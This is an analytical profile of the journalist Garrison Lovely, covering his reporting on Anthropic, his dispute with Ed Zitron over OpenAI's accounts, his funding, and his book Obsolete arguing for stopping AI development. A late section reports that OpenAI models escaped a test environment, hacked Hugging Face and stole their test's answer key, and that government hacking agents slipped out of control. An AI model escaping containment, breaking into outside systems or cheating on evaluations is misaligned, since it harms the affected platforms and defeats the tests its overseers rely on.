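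After the story appeared, Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy did set out the capabilities that would put a model at ASL-4. Lovely added this to the story, but noted that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to the threshold. These were still missing. He also noted that a document linked from Anthropic's version history discussed the change. This weakens the claim that Anthropic made the change "quietly", although few people would have looked for it in a marked-up PDF.

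One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, since it described the ASL-3 protections as precautionary and had not determined that the model needed them. The company can therefore argue that it followed the letter of the policy, and it had withdrawn the promise seven months before the release. Lovely's larger point still holds, because it was about how easily Anthropic could withdraw a promise. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the central commitment of the 2023 policy, which was to stop training a model, and not deploy it, if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. This time Anthropic announced the change openly, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, argued that walking back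 promises hurts a company even when it has a strong reason to do so.

### "Business-ending"

In June 2025 Lovely reported on a provision in the Republicans' "One Big Beautiful Bill" that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. A month later he wrote about Anthropic again in Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit*. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping millions of pirated ones was not. He then allowed the authors to sue as a class, which no American court had done before in a case about training generative AI.

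The phrase "business-ending" comes from Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, and Lovely's arithmetic shows why Lee used it. The law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, and the pirated collections held five to seven million books. If only two million counted and the jury chose the minimum, Anthropic would owe $1.5 billion. At the maximum, it would owe $750 billion for five million books. Lovely was more cautious than the article's headline, writing that no jury would award the larger sum, that judges often cut huge awards, and that "company-killing penalties may be unlikely". Anthropic's own lawyers had called the damages potentially "business-threatening", though Lovely pointed out that they had reason to exaggerate.

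Anthropic told him that it "respectfully disagrees" with the decision, saying the court had underestimated how hard it would be to establish who owned millions of books in one case. Lovely quoted the embarrassing reply, "zlibrary my beloved," that a company co-founder got from a colleague after finding a copy of a pirate library the FBI had shut down. He also credited the company with later spending millions on used books, which it cut apart and scanned. No rival had publicly done the same.

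Lovely complained that outside the legal and publishing press, only Reuters and The Verge had covered the class ruling, and neither had mentioned the danger to Anthropic. Three days later, Fortune ran a similar story, *A copyright lawsuit over pirated books could result in 'business-ending' damages* (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, according to *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic*, a web page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the authors.

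The settlement total happens to match Lovely's low estimate, but it did not come close to putting Anthropic out of business. The company was seeking investment at a valuation of more than $100 billion when he wrote the story. Fortune (2026) reported that when Sony's and Warner's music publishers sued Anthropic in 2026, they complained that the settlement was too small to deter a company that hoped to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion.

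### Work for other publications

Lovely kept freelancing while he wrote the newsletter. In January 2025 he argued in TIME that AI progress had not stalled but had become harder for the public to see. By November 2026 his About page also listed Nature, Bloomberg and MIT Technology Review, none of which had been on it a year earlier.

Lovely's MIT Technology Review article came out in December 2025, in a year when he had mostly stopped reporting to finish his book. He announced it in the newsletter as "The Doomers Feel Undeterred". He had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio again, along with Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress; and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His main finding was that they felt undeterred. Because they were already known for their warnings, this is weak evidence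 of whether anyone else had become more or less worried.

In August 2026 he wrote for TIME again, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argued that AI models are unpredictable and that "their risks scale with their capabilities", according to TIME's page of his articles. The next day he reported in the newsletter that the British government's AI Security Institute had also lost control of hacking agents.

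### Funding and independence

Omidyar Network chose Lovely as one of three Reporters in Residence for six months beginning in January 2025, alongside the journalists Caroline Haskins and Tekendra Parmar. The residency paid a monthly stipend and travel expenses and gave the reporters "full editorial control". The announcement did not include the amount, but a listing for the following year's round, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel. Lovely's About page mentions no other fellowship.

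The page also lists a grant from JueYan Zhang, through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, that pays for part of the work, but gives no amount or date. According to the page, Obsolete "maintains complete editorial independence". The page did not list the grant in November 2025, so Lovely may have received the money after publishing the three investigations. He had previously received a grant from EA Funds and worked as a consultant for Longview Philanthropy.

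A funder can influence coverage without asking for anything. It can pick reporters who already share its interests, and Omidyar Network said when it invited applications that it would favor subjects close to its priorities. A freelancer who hopes for another grant may also avoid stories that would embarrass the funder. If an AI safety fund influenced coverage in these ways, it would probably lead to more stories about catastrophic risk and gentler treatment of the charities and researchers who work on it, which would not necessarily benefit AI companies.

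The best evidence of Lovely's independence is his reporting on Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded because they wanted a safer company. He disclosed in the May 2025 story that Omidyar Network, then funding him, had also invested in Anthropic, so the stipend evidently did not protect the company from criticism. But that story criticized Anthropic for falling short of the safety movement's own standards, so an AI safety donor would probably have welcomed it. The lawsuit story is a harder test because it was bad news for a company that many people in the movement want to succeed. One reader commented that "we really need Anthropic to be fine."

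Reporting on the safety funders would be even stronger evidence. Lovely did some of this in Jacobin in 2024, when he described Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, but the newsletter's headlines from December 2025 to September 2026 include nothing similar. The money probably didn't change his opinions, since he had set them out in the Jacobin cover story before he had the residency and, as far as is known, before he had Zhang's grant. Such grants probably have more effect on the range of journalism that gets published, because they allow reporters who worry about extinction to spend months on it, while reporters who think the danger is exaggerated have to find other funding.

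### The dispute with Ed Zitron

Lovely's most contentious post of 2026 was about Ed Zitron, another critic of the AI industry. Zitron, a public relations consultant who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, is one of the loudest voices arguing that generative AI is a financial bubble. In June he obtained figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. He wrote about them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, calling the company's condition "deeply concerning" and saying he could not see how it would become sustainable.

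Lovely answered that week with Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. Zitron had long argued that AI companies lose money even on their paying customers. In November 2025 he said that inference, the computing needed to answer users, cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue. If that were true, growth would only bring bankruptcy sooner. If customers pay more than they cost to serve, enough growth could eventually cover the expense of training new models. The leaked figures, in billions of dollars, support the second description:

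| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Zitron's claim about inference could be true only if OpenAI recorded much of that cost somewhere else. Several readers suspected it was in sales and marketing. But The Information had reported in April that OpenAI includes computing for free users in its cost of revenue. The research group Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI made a gross profit on GPT-5, with $6 billion in revenue and about $4 billion in inference computing costs.

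Lovely overstated his case when he wrote that the figures show "definitively" that OpenAI makes far more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve. The figures cover the whole company and don't separate ChatGPT from its other products. The cost of finding customers is a bigger problem for his argument. After sales and marketing, OpenAI was about $60 million short in 2024 and $160 million short in 2025, before any research spending. Marketing spending had also grown faster than revenue. A reader of Obsolete raised this in the comments and asked why this spending would stop growing while revenue kept rising.

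Zitron's response is known mainly from Lovely, who wrote in the comments that Zitron now seemed to count training costs against the gross margin. Lovely called this moving the goalposts. The claim differs from the one about inference, but it is reasonable, because a model loses much of its value once a competitor releases a better one. A company that stops training will soon have little to sell, so its research is more like a running cost than a one-time investment. Lovely accepted that research spending might stay high "maybe in perpetuity", but thought revenue could outgrow it. The figures for these two years give this some support, since the operating loss fell from 2.4 times revenue to 1.6 times, although it more than doubled in dollars. He added that he had never said OpenAI had a good business model. In February 2025 he had published a post saying that the Chinese company DeepSeek had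 made it harder for American AI companies ever to become profitable.

Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, by a blogger who dislikes Zitron's AI writing, praised the scoop on the accounts but recalled that in April he had called OpenAI's reported $13 billion of revenue "very unlikely". The blogger also noted that most of the $38.5 billion net loss Zitron emphasized came from an accounting charge of about $30 billion that should not recur. In July, Zitron was still arguing his case in a very long essay, *The OpenAI Bubble*. Lovely had offered to debate him "any time, anywhere".

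One reader accused Lovely of "petty friendly fire" against a fellow critic. He replied that critics have to know what is true to organize effectively, and that people who expect the bubble to burst have less reason to resist the industry. He added that the technology would not go away even if the bubble did burst.

Lovely wrote about OpenAI again on September 2, saying that the company had reportedly broken "the biggest taboo in AI research" and had made an already uncontrolled race worse. On September 10 he wrote about Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but OpenAI says it is not responsible for the group. Lovely wrote in his headline that only OpenAI's employees seemed to believe this.

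## The book Obsolete and the demand to stop, 2023–2026

Lovely wrote the newsletter alongside his first book, Obsolete. He began the book around mid-2023, at about the same time as the Jacobin cover story, which he has called the best preview of the book. In April 2026 he announced that he had finished it "after nearly three years", in the newsletter post *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*.

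The book changed a good deal as it developed. OR Books, a small left-wing publisher, first planned a 200-page paperback for November 2025, subtitled "Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence". According to a bookseller's description of *Obsolete* (2025), the book would introduce AI and the idea that it could lead to human extinction. It would be the first book on the subject to focus on how competition between companies and between great powers makes AI more dangerous, and it would end by asking what the left should do. The next subtitle, on a listing for *Obsolete* (2026), was "The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Humanity—and How to Stop It". "Humanity" became "You" in the spring and "Us" by July. The word "extinction" appears five times in the first description but not in the publisher's later one.

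The book's release slipped from November 2025 to June 2026 and then to September, and early copies promised for May were delayed until August. OR Books published it with The Nation on September 29, 2026. By then it had grown to 384 pages, according to the bookseller Porchlight's page for *Obsolete* (2026).

### A machine that produces labor

Lovely thinks the term AGI misleads people. In the excerpt he published with the announcement, he argues that it makes them imagine a new kind of mind, when they should be asking what the technology would do. He would rather describe it as a machine that "doesn't make products or services, but produces labor itself", which he calls the Obsoleting Machine. The Obsoleting Project is his name for the AI industry's attempt to build machines that replace all human labor.

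Earlier automation let owners replace only some of their workers with machines. A tractor did the work of many farmhands but still needed a driver. Anyone who wanted to turn money into more production therefore eventually needed more workers, who take years to raise and educate. A machine that could do any job would remove that limit. Lovely concludes that the Project is "an inequality engine" that would enrich AI developers, owners of capital, bosses and the richest nations while everyone else lost their work. He also considers it unjust because the companies built their systems from humanity's collective labor and kept the profits.

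This argument is weakest in the step from replacing labor to concentrating wealth, which depends on who owns the machines. A government could own them or tax their owners, and share the proceeds. But workers have often won concessions because employers needed them, and they would lose that leverage if machines could do their jobs, so they would have to secure their share before then. Lovely seems to have had something similar in mind in May 2026, when he wrote in the newsletter that AI workers' power was "near its peak". Employees of Google DeepMind in Britain had just voted to unionize, though not for higher pay.

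Lovely calls companies' assurances that they want to help workers, not replace them, "bromides". He points to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter. Compact's *Big Tech’s War on Human Achievement* quotes him describing what he is creating as "a general labor substitute for humans". So Lovely's account of the goal is fair, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic.

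In Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), which came out two days after the book, Lovely traced the goal of replacing human workers back to the first computers and their designers' interest in labor discipline. The article cites payroll data in which Stanford economists found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. The drop is large, but it shows at most that employers are using AI instead of beginners, and is weak evidence on whether a machine could replace everyone.

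### AI reform

The book sorts the AI debate into three camps, as the cover story did, but draws the lines differently. Christopher Webb's Jacobin review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), describes them as the worriers, who think AGI is possible and probably catastrophic; the accelerationists, who want it as soon as possible; and the critics, who doubt it is possible and tend to dismiss talk of it as hype. In 2024 Lovely defined the camp opposed to AI safety mainly by its concern with present harms, but he now defines it more by its skepticism about the technology. This makes it easier for him to agree with its politics while rejecting its forecasts.

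Lovely offers "AI reform" as a fourth position. Reformers accept that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, is "incredible", but think the wrong people are using it for the wrong purposes. They also think present harms and possible catastrophes have the same causes, which he lists as competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. For example, a company that rushes out a chatbot which encourages a teenager's suicide may also rush out a system that can help attack a power grid.

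The shared causes give the two groups of opponents a reason to work together, but one remedy may not serve both. A rule about how chatbots talk to children would do little about a dangerous training run inside a company. AI reform also requires separating the AI worth having from the AI that makes people obsolete, which is hard. Webb describes a software engineer whose colleagues now respond to every difficult problem by suggesting he give it to Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude usually solves it, and he feels interchangeable. Claude is useful to his team, but it is also a step toward replacing him.

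### The Alignment Polycrisis

Lovely's name for the wider problem is the Alignment Polycrisis, which has four layers:

- **Technical:** getting machines to do what people want.
- **Normative:** wanting the right things in the first place.
- **Economic:** companies without regulation will do only as much alignment as helps them compete.
- **Geopolitical:** fear of foreign rivals, which Lovely says people often invoke cynically, drives each country to race, and so confirms the other's fears.

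AI safety researchers work mostly on the technical layer and sometimes on the normative one. The economic layer covers Lovely's 2024 argument to Greenberg that profit-seeking firms will put too little effort into safety.

Lovely thinks solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for dealing with the dangers of the Obsoleting Project. It isn't sufficient because a perfectly obedient machine would still replace workers and give enormous power to whoever controlled it. In July 2026 he asked what it would mean to align such machines "in a world ruled by despots and their imitators". Presumably he thinks it isn't necessary because people could avoid these problems by never building the machine.

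The claim about sufficiency is convincing for technical alignment but less so for normative alignment, since a machine that pursued the right goals might refuse to serve a despot or to impoverish most of humanity. The other claim depends entirely on whether people can stop the Project. If they can't, they will badly need technical alignment, even if it solves only part of the problem.

### From a pause button to stopping

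For most of the time he was writing the book, Lovely's main policy recommendation was to "build a pause button", meaning that governments should prepare a way to halt AI development in case they needed to. In 2024 he also defended SB 1047, which would have let companies keep building more powerful models if they took precautions. He says he was looking for proposals that would improve the odds without getting him "written off as naive". He eventually decided that he "wasn't actually being serious" when he tried to impress "Very Serious People".

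The first of his two reasons for the change was the name. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a newsletter post from July 2026, he explains that once he thought of the industry as the Obsoleting Project, it seemed ridiculous to build a button that might eventually pause it. A pause makes sense if the project is good but risky, and he had come to think the project was objectionable. The case has to rest on the claims about labor and power, because a new name isn't an argument and someone who expects AGI to bring cures and leisure will not accept this one.

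The other reason was that Lovely had to convince himself that stopping was possible despite the unprecedented resources behind the Project. He credits growing public concern about AI and his research on the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he says got President Reagan "to about-face on arms control". He now calls stopping "ambitious, but eminently achievable".

### The Nuclear Freeze

The Freeze campaign spread across the United States in the early 1980s. It asked the American and Soviet governments to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Up to a million people attended a disarmament rally in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983. Reagan opposed the campaign, but he took a softer line toward the Soviet Union from 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class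 of missiles.

The two governments never adopted the freeze, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe months after the House vote. The 1987 treaty also owed much to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, and to Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, so historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. The Freeze is reasonable evidence that a mass movement can help push a hostile president toward arms control. A campaign to stop AI that succeeded to the same degree would probably win only negotiated limits on AI development, which are closer to the pacing that Lovely considers inadequate.

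AI would also be harder to freeze than nuclear weapons. Satellites could count missile silos, and inspectors visited missile sites under the 1987 treaty. Large data centers are also easy to find, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Clearer Thinking, has covered chip tracking, inspections, limits on training and an agreement between the United States and China as ways to buy time. But inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work on the same chips, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. Cheating would also matter more, because a secret project that built the machine Lovely describes could give its owner a decisive advantage, while a few hidden warheads changed little when each side had thousands.

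The commercial pressure is also much greater. Governments were the only customers for nuclear weapons, while AI companies sell to businesses and the public and have investors who expect huge returns. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) argues that regulation would have to be global, which "feels like an impossible prospect", and that the companies' money would make even national rules ineffective. Two governments controlled nearly all the world's warheads in the 1980s, whereas an agreement on AI would have to bind several competing companies in at least two countries and would still have to deal with models that anyone can download.

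The Freeze would have left tens of thousands of warheads in place, but nobody has built a machine that can replace all human labor. This difference favors Lovely, because governments may find it easier to give up something they hope to have than something they already rely on. Still, the history is much stronger evidence for his claim that public pressure can change policy than for his claim that stopping is "eminently achievable".

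### "Pacing the Frontier" and the TIME article

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including cofounders of OpenAI and Anthropic, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This was close to the pause button that Lovely had recommended before he changed his position.

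He responded the same day that the letter was a welcome step but didn't go far enough. He thought the pause button's main appeal was that nobody could object to it. He also blamed the industry for convincing itself and much of Washington that AGI is inevitable, a belief he called the Project's "founding delusion".

Others thought the modesty of the letter was its strength. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that companies and governments would need to cooperate in many possible futures, and that it would be too late if nobody had laid the groundwork. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who had missed the chance to sign, argued instead that rapid change would strain fragile institutions and that a slower pace would give people time to adapt.

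Mowshowitz's point is a problem for Lovely because a stop would need the same tools as a pause. Governments can't enforce either unless they can tell who is training what. Lovely can reasonably say these tools aren't enough, but he needs them, and a letter that gets the industry's own employees to ask for them may help his cause more than he acknowledges.

A week later he published an article in TIME, *What OpenAI’s Hugging Face Hack Tells Us About AI’s Risks*, and reproduced its opening in the newsletter as *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*. OpenAI had reported that two of its models escaped from a test environment, broke into Hugging Face and got the answer key to the test they were taking. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions during the attack. Lovely acknowledged that nobody outside the company yet knew how OpenAI had prompted the models. They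 might have taken an instruction to demonstrate their hacking ability too far, or they might have been cheating in a new and dangerous way. Either way, he thought the attack illustrated the core beliefs of the AI safety camp.

Lovely called the attack a "massive, blaring warning shot", but said people shouldn't have needed one. He considers the attempt to build universal labor-replacing machines "democratically illegitimate" as well as risky, because the effects would be irreversible and reach everyone. He wrote that nobody should pursue such machines further without "strong public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety". Almost the same two conditions appear in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, an October 2025 announcement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

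Lovely's position is less absolute than "stop" suggests, because he would apparently let the work resume if the public agreed and scientists were satisfied. His proposal differs from a pause button, which would let companies keep building until a government found a reason to intervene. Under his proposal, companies would stop first and need consent to start again.

### Slowing without stopping

Amodei opposes a general pause, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law that would require leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

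OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also warned against using this as "an excuse for recklessness". Schneier likewise wanted defenders to have the best AI available, since he saw no prospect of an international agreement. Their argument is strong if some developers would ignore a ban, but weaker if everyone stopped, because much of the danger that defenders need to prepare for would then never arise.

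The testing and the power to block training in Amodei's plan could catch a model that deceives its developers or helps people build weapons. But a model could pass every test and still put millions of people out of work, and a wait of 60 to 90 days is far too short for a society to decide whether it wants that. People who mainly fear a loss of control therefore have good reason to prefer Amodei's plan, which governments could adopt much sooner. It doesn't address the main concern of those who share Lovely's view that replacing human labor is itself the harm.

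### Reception

In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lovely wrote that his "wildest dream" was for the book to do for AI what *Silent Spring* did for environmentalism. He also asked readers to criticize the book in public and warned them that it was not "orthodox AI safety translated for a lay audience".

Webb reviewed the book favorably in Jacobin three weeks before its publication, finding that Lovely dismantled the arguments of the three camps "very successfully in most cases". He observed that Lovely studies obsolescence from above, as a problem of political economy, whereas Sarah O'Connor's recent *We Are Not Machines* approaches it through workers on the ground. Lovely has written for Jacobin since 2020, so it is a sympathetic venue. Publishers Weekly, a trade magazine with no such connection, called the book "a disquieting debut" in a review that Lovely and his publisher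 quote in part.

Some of the warmest praise came from the right. Writing in Compact in July, Gregory Conti, a Princeton political scientist and an editor at large of the magazine, recommended the book to skeptics and adopted the term "obsoleting project". He worries mainly that AI will leave no place for human excellence, while Lovely's complaint is about capital and inequality. This suggests that people who disagree about economics can support the demand to stop, though they might split over what should come afterward.

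The website for Lovely's *Obsolete* carries promotional endorsements from Conti, the television host Krystal Ball, the New York legislator Alex Bores and others. Conti calls it "easily the most important book in the world right now". Lovely interviewed at least one of the endorsers, the economist Daron Acemoglu, for the book. On September 15, Vox published Marina Bolotnikova's interview with Lovely under the headline "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other". He also discussed the book on McKenzie's podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, which also covered how cheap AI affects government surveillance, and in October on the Future of Life Institute's *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*.

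The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, responded more critically before the book was out. It placed Lovely among the "prophets" on one side of a contest between machines and humans that it considered misleading, with Amodei on the other, and argued that AI's meaning will depend on the uses people design for it. "We are still driving the story," it concluded. Lovely would agree that people can still choose, since he thinks they can stop the Project, but he would object to the word "we" because in his account a tiny group of people is driving the story.
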